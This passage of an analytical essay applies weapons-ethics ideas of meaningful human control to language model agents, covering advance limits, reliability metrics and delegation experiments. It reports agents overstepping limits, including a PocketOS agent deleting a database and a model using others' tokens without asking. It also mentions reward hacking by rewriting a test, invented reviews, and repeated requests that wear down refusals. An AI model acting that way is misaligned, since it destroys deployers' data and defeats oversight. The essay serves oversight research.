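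Roff and Moyes deliberately left the content of "meaningful human control" open so that states would have something to negotiate. When critics called the phrase vague, Article 36 (2016) replied that "appropriate" or "effective" control would need defining just as much. That reply is fair, but it also shows how little agreeing on the phrase committed anyone to. According to Article 36's *UK government*, Britain came to describe a working definition of human control as part of "an essential first step" for the 2017 talks. The UN expert group has since switched to "context-appropriate human judgment and control". Wood (2026), in *Autonomous and AI-Enabled Systems*, suggests that some states had come to see the older phrase as too political.

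Roff and Moyes list what makes control stronger: predictable, reliable and transparent technology, accurate information for the user, the ability to act and intervene in time, and accountability. These all make sense for agents too. It is harder to say what a person should have control over. Article 36 argued that the law of war requires human judgment about each attack. One attack may include several targets, but it needs some boundary in space and time, or a single decision could cover a whole campaign. The group feared that autonomous weapons would gradually stretch the meaning of "attack" in this way. With agents, the problem is there from the start, because one instruction can lead to hundreds of actions and no law defines where one decision ends and the next begins.

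### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to define the phrase precisely. They drew on a theory of free will on which people are responsible for an action if it results from a decision process that is their own and responds to reasons. They then treated the machine as part of the process by which people decide and act, and derived two conditions for meaningful human control.

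The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. The test is what the system would do if circumstances were different, such as whether a weapon would hold its fire if children were near the target. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven use an image classifier to show that a system can perform well without tracking what its users care about. The classifier learned to tell wolves from huskies, but it gave the right answers only because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

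Under the tracing condition, at least one person who designs or uses the system must understand what it can do and recognise their own responsibility for its effects. The idea comes from cases like drunk driving, where the driver can't control the car at the moment of the crash but is responsible for having chosen to drink before driving. With a machine, someone else may have made the earlier choice. If a pilot had no way of knowing that an aircraft's collision-avoidance system was badly designed, responsibility may trace back to the designers. A Hoover Institution essay likewise recommends looking at a weapon's whole life cycle, because control at the moment of use may be nearly impossible.

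Neither condition requires anyone to watch the machine while it works. They also leave open whose reasons are relevant (the operator's, the designer's or the legislator's) and how reliably the system must respond to them. A system could meet both conditions while pursuing a bad goal.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven concluded that autonomous weapons would probably fail the tracking condition, partly because they could not follow the reasoning that the law of war requires. A language model agent has an advantage here because it can read that the auditors need certain files until March and leave those files alone, whereas a missile can respond only to differences its designers provided for. But an agent may also misread what people want, as Anthropic's automated check did with "clean up".

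Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini, who also write about autonomous weapons, approached the question by asking what the human is there to do. They identified three roles:

- A fail-safe actor prevents a malfunction from turning into an attack on civilians or excessive damage.
- An accountability attractor is someone who meets the legal conditions for responsibility if the weapon breaks the law.
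- A moral agency enactor makes sure that a person, and not a machine, takes the decisions that affect people's lives, bodies and property.

The roles have to go together, because someone held accountable for a failure they could not prevent is in what Elish called a moral crumple zone. The third role matters little when an agent renames a file but would matter a great deal if the agent decided whether to pay someone's insurance claim.

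### Can limits set in advance replace supervision?

Wood argues that people can have meaningful control over a weapon they do not supervise and cannot recall. Soldiers already use anti-tank mines and long-range artillery, which nobody controls at the moment of impact. A commander can narrow the range of possible results by choosing the place, the time and the description of the target. Wood says the weapon extends the commander's will if the commander understands it well enough to foresee those results.

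Wood gives the example of an anti-tank weapon that finds its targets by radar, sound and vibrations in the ground. It can tell a tank from a car, but not from a bulldozer or a large farm vehicle. A commander can allow for this by keeping it away from building sites and farmland, or by using it at night, when enemy tanks are still out but farmers probably aren't. Using Sean Welsh's terms, Wood says that what matters is the "policy loop", in which people set the rules, rather than the "firing loop", in which the weapon carries them out.

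This contradicts Article 36's view that setting parameters isn't enough. It also challenges the tracking condition, since a thermostat doesn't respond to moral reasons either. Suppose a thermostat's owner forgets to turn up the heat for a visitor whose medical condition makes a cold room dangerous. In Wood's view, the thermostat is still under control, and the owner has used that control badly.

Amoroso and Tamburrini are much less willing to rely on advance limits. They accept such limits only if the area and time are so narrow that the human is really the one choosing the targets. Their example is Brimstone, a British missile that can search for targets inside a box an operator has drawn on the map. That mode did not fit the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, so in 2007 the Royal Air Force asked for a version that let a person pick out the target with a laser.

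Both sides accept that narrow limits can work and disagree mostly about how narrow they must be. A reasonable standard is that limits set in advance are enough if the person who sets them would accept every result they allow, or has good reason to risk the bad ones. A thermostat easily meets this standard because it can only change the temperature. As the possible results become more varied, it matters more whether the machine responds to the right reasons.

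Wood's conditions would exclude many agents. Wood thinks weapons should not run open-ended programs, and the argument does not cover systems that learn while in use. Most agents don't learn in this way, but those in the *Agents of Chaos* study came close, because they could rewrite their own instructions. Wood also sets a low bar for control. On this view, someone who fires blindly into the air controls the gun but uses it with gross negligence. By that standard, PocketOS controlled the agent that deleted its database. This standard may help establish who was at fault, but a company needs more control than that to protect its data.

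### From weapon limits to agent limits

Most of Wood's limits have a counterpart for agents, and each counterpart leaves something open.

| Limit on a weapon | Counterpart for an agent | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Target type, such as vehicles that look and sound like tanks | Permissions for particular actions on particular files or servers | Whether a permitted action is a good way to do the task |
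| Area, such as one square on a map | The accounts that the agent can use | Effects on people and programs that act on the agent's output |
| Duration, such as switching off after an hour | A time limit, and passwords that expire | Anything the agent has scheduled to run later |
| Load, such as a single grenade | A cap on spending, or on the number of emails or deletions | Harm that costs nothing and takes one action |

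The translation fails in one important respect, because an agent's permissions are specified separately from what its user wants. For an anti-tank weapon, the description of the target covers both what the weapon may attack and what the commander wants it to destroy. An agent has to decide how to use its permissions to carry out the user's instruction. If it may delete storage volumes, it can clear out the unused ones or destroy the one that holds the company's records. The deployer could name the volumes that are safe to delete, but identifying them is much of the work the agent was meant to do.

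The same problem affects area and duration. Article 36 reasoned that, in equally complex surroundings, a machine that operates over a larger area or for longer is less predictable and so less under control. But an agent can stray far from its original task in a few minutes without leaving its permitted accounts. At PocketOS, an agent strayed that far during a single attempt to fix a login problem.

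A deployer can let an agent make only changes that somebody can reverse. Weapons don't allow this limit because nobody can undo an explosion, but people can undo many of the things agents do. For example, a cloud company can make deletions reversible for a time, as Railway did. The limit doesn't depend on the agent interpreting its task correctly, although it doesn't help with secrets that have already leaked.

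### "Reduce our cloud bill"

Suppose a company pays $40,000 a month to rent cloud servers and storage. The finance manager tells an agent with an administrator's account to "reduce our cloud bill". The agent finds four possible savings.

| Change | Monthly saving | What the company would give up |
|---|---|---|
| Switch off test servers that look idle | $5,000 | Very little, unless one is in the middle of a long job |
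| Delete backups more than a week old | $4,000 | The chance to recover from a mistake that people notice late |
| Remove the standby copy of the live database | $7,000 | Protection if the main copy fails |
| Commit to renting servers for three years at a discount | $6,000 | The freedom to leave or to rent fewer servers |

All four changes comply with the instruction, and together they would save $22,000 a month. The manager would probably not want all of them, but nothing in the instruction indicates that.

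To check whether the agent tracks a reason, an engineer could give it the same task in two test copies of the system. In one copy, the company's files include a contract that requires the company to keep backups for 90 days. If the agent proposes to delete the old backups in both copies, it isn't tracking that reason. The engineer should also change something irrelevant, such as a server's name from "archive" to "old-archive". If that changes the agent's plan, the agent may be relying on names the way the wolf classifier relied on snow.

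Checking one action at a time can miss a problem that builds up slowly. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, imagine an agent that manages a research leader's correspondence. It has a good reason for declining each meeting, such as a slot that is already taken. But over a week it turns away mostly students, because they tend to ask at short notice, even though the leader cares a great deal about supervising them. Baum and colleagues call wider commitments like this "distal" reasons, and the reasons for a single action "proximal" reasons. The cloud agent could delete old backups one at a time, each a sensible saving, until the company could recover nothing from before last week.

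This example fails the tracing condition even if the agent does everything right. The manager knows why the company wants to save money but not what a standby database is for. The engineer who set up the agent knows what it is for but hasn't heard about the task. The model's developer knows how the model tends to behave but nothing about the company. Together they may understand everything relevant, but the condition requires at least one person with a proper understanding. The company could easily fix this by having the engineer rewrite the instruction and take responsibility for the job.

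The engineer could then set limits. The agent may read all the billing records and switch off test servers, but it may not delete anything, change the live system or sign contracts, and its password expires on Friday evening. Within these limits it can make only the first change, which saves $5,000, or 12.5% of the bill. It can only propose the other three. More than three-quarters of the possible savings still depend on a person's decision, but the engineer makes three decisions instead of hundreds, each about something the company understands better than the agent does.

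Even the first change carries some risk, because a server that looks idle may be holding unsaved results from a month-long calculation. The limits keep such a mistake small, but only an agent that looks for signs of unfinished work, or asks, would avoid it. The engineer is both the fail-safe actor and the accountability attractor here, which is fair because the engineer had the knowledge and the power to set the limits.

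### Wider control, or command instead?

Recent writers have applied the concept of meaningful human control beyond weapons. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) adapts tracking and tracing to scientific research. *The Journal of Prompt-Engineered (Moral) Philosophy* (2025) uses tracing to ask whether someone who writes a paper with AI understands and endorses the result. In *Human-controllable AI*, Liu and Xu (2025) apply the concept to AI in general. They would let AI act alone on low-risk tasks, require human supervision for moderate-risk ones, and limit AI to assisting people with high-risk ones.

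This division works better for systems with one function. The cloud agent's task includes both switching off a test server and removing the protection for a live database, so the company would have to grade each action rather than the task as a whole. Some tasks are also hard to grade in advance. Liu and Xu give basic customer support as an example of low-risk work, but Air Canada lost a case over a chatbot that did roughly that job.

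Baum and colleagues' proposal suits agents better. The person who delegates the work writes a "normative agenda" before the agent starts. It sets out the purposes of the work, what the agent may and may not do, the wider considerations it should weigh, and when it must ask a person. Afterwards the person examines what the agent did and revises the agenda. For the cloud bill, the person might write that recovering from an outage matters more than saving money, and that the agent must ask before it changes anything customers use.

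Baum and colleagues accept that nobody can list every relevant consideration, so the agenda needs regular revision. They also insist that revision counts as oversight only if some mechanism makes the agent respond to it. But they offer a philosophical account and report no trial, and revision comes too late to prevent harm from serious mistakes in the first version. Hard limits on what the agent can destroy are therefore still necessary.

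*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing control with command. Hepworth and colleagues argue that close control defeats the purpose of an autonomous machine and depends on communications that an enemy can jam. Western armies already practise "mission command", in which a commander explains the purpose of an operation and subordinates decide how to carry it out. Hepworth and colleagues want commanders to treat machines similarly, although they accept that the mutual trust between soldiers doesn't extend to machines.

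They illustrate this with a fictional robotic vehicle that takes a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander tells it to stay concealed and to report, with a recommendation, if changing route would add more than 5% to the journey. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour would add 7%. The vehicle sends a message, but it doesn't arrive. The vehicle takes the detour anyway because it judges that this serves the commander's purpose, and the commander later approves the decision.

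Command looks attractive in the story because the vehicle judges correctly. But if a machine may set aside a limit whenever it thinks its user's purpose requires it, the user can no longer rely on that limit to know what can happen. The agent at PocketOS also went beyond its instructions to get its job done, and no one there approved afterwards. Command describes well how people give agents tasks, since they state a purpose and leave the method open. It can replace supervision of every step, but not the permissions and spending caps that a program enforces regardless of what the agent concludes.

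Critics also object that meaningful human control is too vague to test. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* describes the concept as still relatively vague and contested in law, and Liu and Xu concede that it is more a philosophy of control than "a specific, actionable theory". The objection is right about the phrase as a whole, because no test could show that a company has "meaningful" control of an agent until somebody says what that requires.

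The parts are easier to test. An engineer could run the cloud task fifty times with the 90-day contract on file and fifty times without it. An agent that tracks the contract should keep the old backups in the first set and be willing to delete them in the second. The second set is necessary because an agent that never deletes anything would pass the first. To test tracing, the company could ask the responsible engineer before each run to predict what the agent will do. To test the limits, someone could try to make the agent break them.

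Somebody still has to set a pass mark for the scores these tests produce. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* treats tracking as a matter of degree, and Roff and Moyes expected that deciding where to draw the line would be political. A company can reasonably choose its own pass mark when only its own data is at risk, but lawmakers have a stronger claim to set one when an agent could harm strangers. The scores also cover only the reasons that somebody thought to vary, and they are of little use if the agent behaves differently the next time it gets the same task.

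## Are agents unpredictable in the way autonomous weapons are?

Critics of autonomous weapons mostly worried about a machine that passes its tests and then fails in conditions its testers never tried. Language model agents can fail this way too, but they can also give different results when someone repeats the same task under the same conditions. However, engineers can run an agent thousands of times in a test copy of its environment and count the failures, while armies can't replicate a war to test weapons this way.

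### A tested weapon in an untested place

Image-recognition software learns from examples what a tank looks like. If its developers collected the examples in a desert, its test results there are a poor guide to how well it will work in snow, or against an enemy who covers tanks with branches. In *Known Unknowns* (2021), a study for UNIDIR, Arthur Holland Michel argued that good data is especially hard to collect in war, because conditions change quickly and the enemy tries to deceive the system. He called the failures of autonomous systems "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable".

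More testing would help only up to a point. In *Predictability and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*, Wallach (2016) told the UN weapons talks that only exhaustive testing could show whether a complex system will behave erratically, and that no military could afford it. Each corrected error or added feature can change the system's behaviour, so the testers have to start again, and they can never finish if the weapon learns in the field. Wallach recommended a broad prohibition with perhaps a few exceptions.

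In *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Colijn and Podar (2025) likewise warn that rigorously tested weapons may behave harmfully in real conditions. Two of the causes they list are familiar from language models. In reward hacking, a system finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted, as the coding agent would have done if it had rewritten the calendar test to accept 29 days. In goal misgeneralisation, a system learns a goal that matches the intended one during training but differs elsewhere.

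*UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand, 2021) raised a separate worry, that hidden interactions between systems can create feedback loops. Suppose two navies program their patrol boats to answer any shot with a slightly stronger one. Each boat would pass its tests on its own, but one faulty sensor could start a battle between them.

Agents can get into similar loops. Suppose one shop's agent keeps the price of a book 25% above a rival's because customers trust the shop more, while the rival's agent matches the first shop's price. The price rises by 25% each round, and after ten rounds a $20 book costs about $186. Both agents are doing what their owners asked, so testing either one alone would not reveal the problem. This worry therefore carries over to agents, although the loop would not kill anyone and a price cap would stop it.

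### What "predictable" means

Governments widely agreed that autonomous weapons should be predictable. But UNIDIR's *Mystery Machines* said in 2020 that nobody had made clear what role predictability played in following the law, or how to measure and enforce the right amount of it. Holland Michel's study *The Black Box, Unlocked* separated two meanings of the word. A system is technically predictable if it performs its task as well in use as it did in testing, and operationally predictable if people can anticipate its individual actions.

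A drone that maps tunnels may be technically predictable and produce an accurate map every time. Its crew still can't know whether it will turn left or right at the first fork, because they don't know what is down there. Similarly, the programmer with the leap-year problem didn't know which file the agent would open, and had no reason to care. This operational unpredictability matters when the machine could take actions that its user would never accept.

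Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence for National Security*, define predictability as how well one can answer the question "what will an AI system do?" They apply it to correct and incorrect results alike, so a system that always makes the same mistake is predictable. This supports an objection in *Spotlight Session on Autonomous Weapons Systems at ICRC 34th International Conference* (2024), a set of remarks at a Red Cross conference: "Focusing on predictability is unlikely to reduce awful outcomes." An army that wants to bomb a hospital would prefer a predictable missile. But people trying to avoid harm also need to know what their machine will do, and most people who deploy agents are in that position.

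Holland Michel's study also recommended standard metrics for grading predictability, according to *UNIDIR New Report on the Predictability and Understandability in Military AI*. Researchers have since developed some predictability metrics for agents.

### The same task, five times

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, based their measures on safety engineering in fields such as aviation, nuclear power and car manufacturing. American aviation rules, for example, require flight-critical software to run the same way every time. Rabanser and colleagues measured four things:

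- Consistency is how far an agent gives the same result when it repeats a task.
- Robustness is how well it copes with failed tools, changed data formats and reworded instructions.
- Predictability, in their narrower sense, is how well the agent's stated confidence matches its results.
- Safety is how rarely it breaks rules, and how little harm it does when it breaks them.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, which involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. τ-bench simulates customer service. They used 26 of its 50 airline tasks, such as changing a booking or issuing a refund, because other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24. Each agent did every task five times.

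A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and the software that runs it normally picks among the likely ones at random, so an agent can give five different answers to the same question. Rabanser and colleagues turned this randomness off where they could, but some variation remained. A server handles many requests at once, and its calculations round slightly differently depending on how busy it is. If two words are almost equally probable, that difference can determine which one is picked. In a long task, one different word near the start may lead the agent to a different file or tool.

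Rabanser and colleagues score the consistency of an agent's results by calculating (2p − 1)² for each task, where p is the agent's success rate on that task, and averaging over all tasks. A task scores 1 if the agent always solves it or always fails it, and 0 if the agent solves it exactly half the time.

Suppose two agents both have an average success rate of 60%. The steady agent always solves the same 60% of tasks and always fails the rest, so it scores 1 for consistency on every task and overall. The erratic agent has a 60% chance of solving any task, so it scores (2 × 0.6 − 1)², or 0.04, on each. It might approve a refund for three of five customers with identical claims.

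The steady agent's owner can find out which tasks it fails and give those to somebody else, but the erratic agent's owner can't, because its failures aren't confined to particular tasks. The erratic agent has about an 8% chance of solving a given task five times in a row, but a 99% chance of solving it at least once in five attempts. It would look excellent in a demonstration that showed only the best of five attempts.

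The published scores probably overstate the consistency of erratic agents. With only five attempts, chance makes results on some tasks look more consistent than they are, and the erratic agent would score about 0.23 on average instead of 0.04. Rabanser and colleagues add that agents may be less consistent in normal use, where some randomness often improves a model's performance.

Even so, consistency was low in all 15 models. Agents that could solve a task often failed it on another attempt. They tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order, which makes their work harder to audit. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to attempt a task.

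Consistency isn't useful by itself, though. Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, solved only 20.5% of the airline tasks but scored 0.761 for consistent results, according to Princeton HAL's *Claude 3 Haiku*, because it mostly failed the same tasks every time. GPT-5.5, one of the newest models in the study, solved 79.5% of the airline tasks and 62.8% of the GAIA tasks. Its overall consistency, which also covers the agent's steps and costs, was 0.84 on the airline tasks and 0.61 on GAIA, according to Princeton HAL's *Agent*. The GAIA score is more worrying, because GAIA's tasks are more open-ended and closer to the work people increasingly give to agents.

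### What improved in two years

Overall reliability, which leaves out safety, rose only slightly over the 24 months that the models span. It improved moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on GAIA. But some of the measures that make up this average improved more than the average did.

The newest models broke far fewer rules on the airline tasks. Their most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount, and serious violations were rare. A language model judged the violations, so the exact figures are less certain than the trend.

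Agents also became better calibrated, meaning that their stated confidence came closer to their actual success rate. But an agent that states 70% confidence on every task and solves 70% of them is perfectly calibrated, and its owner still can't tell which results to check. For that, the agent must be more confident when it is right than when it is wrong, which Rabanser and colleagues call discrimination. Discrimination generally improved on the airline tasks but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones.

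Rabanser and colleagues asked for these confidence ratings after each task. A rating at that point can help someone decide whether to trust a report, but it comes too late to prevent a deletion.

In the robustness tests, most models coped well with failed tools, renamed data fields and changed date formats. They had more trouble when instructions were reworded without changing the meaning. Agents seem less brittle in unfamiliar surroundings than the image-recognition software that worried Holland Michel. But a changed date format is a mild test compared with an enemy's camouflage, and Rabanser and colleagues accept that they tested only a small part of what agents may meet.

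Agents may remain unreliable even as models improve. Rabanser and colleagues accept that an agent that never fails is perfectly consistent, but they think current agents are far from perfect. The stronger models released since their study may well be more consistent on the same tasks, but people also give better agents harder work, where success is less certain.

### The same mistake, or a different one each time

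In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) asked whether AI models fail by consistently doing the wrong thing or by behaving erratically. To answer this, they separated bias from variance. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilograms too high has a bias, while one that gives the same person a different reading each time has a high variance. In their formula, a model's error equals its bias squared plus its variance. They call the share that comes from variance "error-incoherence". It is 0 if the model makes the same mistakes every time and 1 if all its errors come from inconsistency.

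The two agents with a 60% success rate illustrate this. If a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the erratic agent averages 0.6 on any task. That is 0.4 below the target of 1, so its squared bias is 0.16. Its variance is 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24, which is 60% of its total error of 0.40. The steady agent fails the same tasks every time, so none of its error comes from variance.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on tasks that included difficult science questions, questions about AI safety and real software faults for agents to fix. In most of the tests, each model answered every question at least 30 times. The longer the models reasoned and the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. On the questions that needed the most reasoning, variance accounted for most of the error.

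Hägele and colleagues also compared attempts at the same question, because harder questions take longer and difficulty might explain this pattern. The longer attempts still had more incoherent errors, although they were about as accurate as the shorter ones. This doesn't prove that long reasoning causes erratic failures, since a model whose reasoning has already gone wrong may also take longer to finish. A user can still treat an unusually long run as a reason to check the result.

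The effect of model size was mixed. In the Qwen3 family, larger models made fewer errors overall. Their errors became more consistent on easy questions but tended to become less consistent on the hardest ones, though that trend was noisy. Error-incoherence is the share of error that comes from inconsistency, so it can rise even as failures become rarer. An agent that solves every task 99% of the time would have an error-incoherence of 0.99, even though it rarely fails.

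Combining several answers to the same question reduced the incoherence. Agents can't combine actions in the same way, because an action such as deleting a database may be irreversible. However, a deployer could ask for five separate plans before letting the agent act, and send the task to a person if the plans conflict.

Hägele and colleagues expect future AI to cause something like industrial accidents more often than it consistently pursues a wrong goal. Their evidence is limited to a few models from 2025 and to tasks with a known target. Real incidents can also combine both kinds of failure. Nobody could have predicted when the agent at PocketOS would delete the company's data, but the tendency was known, because Anthropic had already seen the same model use other people's tokens without asking.

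### Predicting one act and predicting a rate

People can often estimate how frequently an agent will fail, even if they can't say when. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) describes language model output as inherently unpredictable, but accepts that thorough evaluation can reduce the problem. Both claims can be true if the first is about single outputs and the second is about rates. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) defines predictability in terms of measurable results, such as performance and safety, which people can predict without foreseeing each step.

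The older claim about autonomous weapons was that a machine that chooses its own actions in open surroundings will sometimes do things nobody can predict. This applies to language model agents too, but the same agent can also act differently in identical surroundings, so testing a task once proves little. The remedy also differs, because engineers can easily repeat the test and measure how often each behavior occurs.

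People can usually be held responsible for a harm if they knew how often it tends to happen, even if they could not predict when. Suppose an agent deletes something important once in every 10,000 tasks, and a company gives it 50 tasks a day. The chance of at least one such deletion within a year is about 84%. A company that knows this and keeps no backups has reason to expect that kind of harm, which is enough for blame.

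Spazian and colleagues thought it might be impossible to hold people responsible for a weapon's technical failure if nobody could specifically anticipate it. But they also suggested that the fact that all autonomous systems fail might be a reason to anticipate harm. For agents, as for any other software, that fact is too weak a reason by itself. A measured rate of a particular kind of damage is a much stronger one. Developers who publish such rates therefore make it harder for deployers to claim that they couldn't have anticipated the damage. Developers who could easily measure the rates but choose not to are partly to blame for what they don't know.

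Whether knowing an agent's error rate is enough to control it depends on the harm an error could do. If an airline's agent issues a wrong refund in one case out of 100, the airline can set money aside, check a sample of cases and stop the agent if errors increase, all without knowing which refund will be wrong. If the agent might wipe the only copy of the airline's bookings, a low error rate is not enough. Somebody has to foresee that action and stop it, or set limits beforehand that make it impossible. Miller similarly argues that unpredictability in weapons reduces control without necessarily ending it, and that the acceptable amount depends on factors such as the weapon's explosive power, its range and whether civilians are nearby.

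Measuring rare failures takes many tests. To be 95% confident that an agent fails less than once in 1,000 tasks, an engineer needs about 3,000 runs without a failure, and for less than once in 100,000, about 300,000 runs. Five attempts at each of 26 airline tasks make 130 runs, so an agent that broke no rules in any of them could still break a rule in about one task in 43. American aviation regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic error in a billion flight hours, and nobody has tested an agent to anything near that standard.

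A measured rate can also go out of date. Wallach's point about retesting applies whenever a developer replaces the model behind an agent, although rerunning software tests overnight is far easier than repeating a missile trial. Even an accurate average may not show that failures happen at the same time, since a change to one popular website may cause errors in every agent that runs on the same model.

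An ordinary failure rate is least useful when someone is trying to make the agent fail. Rabanser and colleagues measured only natural variation and accidental faults, and deliberately left out attackers. An enemy in war looks for the conditions in which a weapon fails, and a stranger who can send messages to an agent can do the same with very little effort. If an agent refuses a harmful request 99% of the time and each attempt is independent, someone who sends the request 100 times has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

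## Does handing a task to a machine make conduct better or worse?

Failure rates measure what an agent does with a task, but people may also behave differently when a machine will do it for them. Critics of drones thought that distance and safety make people more willing to do harm, while the American roboticist Ronald Arkin thought that a machine without fear or anger could behave better than a soldier. Experiments support a version of the critics' claim for agents, although the effect seems to depend on how vaguely people can state what they want rather than on how far away they are. Arkin's claim is less well supported, because agents' conduct varies greatly with their training even though none of them has a body or a life to lose.

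### Killing from a distance

The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton, who had treated Vietnam veterans, distinguished two ways of killing in war. One is to think of the enemy as less than human. The other, which he called "technological distancing", is to be so far from the victims that psychologically they don't exist. Olsthoorn (2022), in *Killing from a Safe Distance*, thinks Lifton foreshadowed much of the later criticism of drones. Sparrow (2009), in *Predators or Plowshares?*, wrote that the distance between drone operators and their targets greatly reduces the psychological barriers to killing. Sharkey (2012), in *Killing Made Easy*, placed military robots at the end of a long series of weapons, from stones and bows to cannon and missiles, that had each made killing easier.

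In *A Theory of the Drone*, the French philosopher Grégoire Chamayou is more concerned with risk than with distance. On his view, soldiers are permitted to kill each other partly because each side risks being killed by the other. According to an LSE blog post, war without that mutual risk degenerates into execution.

Bradley Strawser, a philosopher at the US Naval Postgraduate School, had argued in 2010 that armies have a duty to use drones. The argument runs roughly as follows:

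1. A commander who orders someone to achieve a good goal should not expose them to lethal risk, unless the risk helps to achieve the goal in a way that safer means can't.
2. A drone protects its pilot from that risk.
3. So if a military action is justified, and a drone can carry it out as justly as any other weapon, the commander must use the drone.

Strawser called the first step the principle of unnecessary risk. The principle also explains why a police force that has a robot should send it to defuse a bomb. The conclusion covers only actions that are already justified. In a newspaper article quoted in First Things' *Drone Use Is (or at least can be) Moral*, Strawser called drones preferable if they are "capable of being more discriminate" than weapons that endanger their operators.

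The critics' best objection is that governments will start more wars, or order more strikes, if their own people are safe. *The Morality of Killing* (2012), a blog post that presses this objection, quotes Strawser conceding that this is "certainly possible". 1000-Word Philosophy's *The Ethics of Drone Strikes* (2014) considers the reply that drones only continue a long history of moving soldiers further from their enemies, and that people accept the earlier weapons. This reply shows that drones aren't uniquely bad, but the earlier weapons may also have made governments more willing to fight.

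Whether a drone makes conduct better or worse depends largely on what would have happened without it. During the Kosovo war of 1999, NATO lost nobody while about 500 civilians died, and the military ethicist Martin Cook noted that bombing from lower altitudes would have been more precise but riskier for the pilots. A drone can fly low and slowly without endangering anyone on board, so it may kill fewer civilians than a jet on the same mission. But Olsthoorn points out that governments also use drones where they would never send a jet, as in the targeted killings in Pakistan and Yemen. Without drones, there would have been no strike in such cases, and so fewer civilian deaths.

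A 2014 critique in La Vie des idées objected that the real target of Chamayou's book was the American policy of targeted killing, not the drone. But the two are hard to separate if the policy is attractive mainly because drones make it safe.

### Do drone crews find it easy?

Early reports compared flying a drone to playing a video game. Peter Lee, a former Royal Air Force chaplain who studied British Reaper crews, found that physical distance doesn't automatically make crews emotionally detached. He thought the crew of a fast jet flying low over an enemy might be more detached than a crew watching through a Reaper's cameras. Like other soldiers, drone pilots can suffer from post-traumatic stress and from moral injury, the lasting distress of having done or seen something one believes is wrong.

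Chamayou doubted some of the reports of distress among drone operators. Geographical Imaginations' *Theory of the drone 9* recounts that the journalist behind one such report had interviewed five pilots and sensor operators, none of whom said the work had particularly troubled them. Five interviews are too few to establish whether drone operators generally find the work distressing.

Even solid evidence of distress would rebut only part of the criticism. It would count against the idea that a screen makes crews indifferent, but a pilot who suffers afterwards may still have fired more readily at the time. It would also have no bearing on the politicians who order the strikes, since they don't have to watch them.

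A drone crew chooses a particular target and watches what happens to it, whereas someone who gives a language model agent a goal need not choose the harmful act, see the victim, or even know that there was one. If people behave worse when they are removed from the details of what they do, the effect could be stronger with agents than with drones.

### Ten rolls of a die

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people cheat more when they delegate a task to a machine. In the main task, a standard measure of dishonesty, participants watched ten rolls of a die on a screen and reported each result. They earned one US cent for each 1 they reported, two cents for each 2, and so on. Everybody saw the same ten rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents and one who reported ten sixes earned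 60.

In the first study, Köbis and colleagues randomly assigned 597 American participants either to report the rolls themselves or to instruct a simple computer program to report them. There were three ways to instruct the program.

| How the participant reported | Participants | Honest |
|---|---|---|
| In person | 152 | 95% |
| By writing a rule for each roll, such as "if the die shows 2, report 2" | 142 | about 75% |
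| By choosing one of three sets of example reports for the program to learn from | 150 | about 50% |
| By setting a dial with seven positions, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | 153 | about 15% |

People who wrote rules had to state the lie explicitly, while those who turned the dial towards profit could leave the method to the program. Köbis and colleagues argue that leaving it to the program makes lying morally easier, because people can avoid seeing themselves as liars. They hadn't expected honesty to fall among the rule writers too. Perhaps writing one false rule is easier than reporting false results again and again.

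Some of the fall in honesty to 15% may come from carelessness, or from the number of dishonest positions on the dial, rather than from a greater willingness to cheat. Only one of the seven positions counted as honest, so a participant who set the dial at random would have had about a 14% chance of appearing honest. Köbis and colleagues found the same main results when they looked at the size of the reported numbers, but careless settings would raise those too. Changing the dial's labels made no real difference. At the least, many people accepted a false report from the program that they would probably not have made themselves.

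A second study repeated the design with 801 people and let them choose whether to delegate. About half did, however they could instruct the program, and honesty among those who delegated fell from one method of instruction to the next by almost the same amounts as in the first study. This is a good replication, although the same team ran it and the stakes were again only a few cents.

### What people ask for in ordinary language

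People usually instruct language model agents in words, not with a dial. In their third study, Köbis and colleagues asked 390 people to write instructions for the die-roll task, both for another person and for a machine. The writers said about 25% of their instructions asked for some cheating, about the same share as in the group that wrote rules. Outside raters put the share at 40%. The researchers found no clear evidence that participants asked machines to cheat more than they asked other people to.

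In a fourth study, participants earned money by sorting numbers and then had to declare their income, with a 35% tax going to the Red Cross. On average, they told machines to declare 82.9% of their income and told people to declare 85.0%. The difference was statistically significant but small.

These two studies are closer to the way people use agents, and their results are much less alarming than those from the dial. People don't seem to be much more dishonest when they delegate to a software assistant than to a human one. But instructions in words can also be vague, and in open-ended work they often are. A shop owner who tells an agent to "get our rating up by Friday" hasn't asked for invented reviews, yet might not look closely at how the rating rose. If the agent does invent reviews, customers can be misled without anyone having intended it. Köbis and colleagues mention a real writing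 tool that drew sanctions because it turned users' general guidance into specific, false product reviews.

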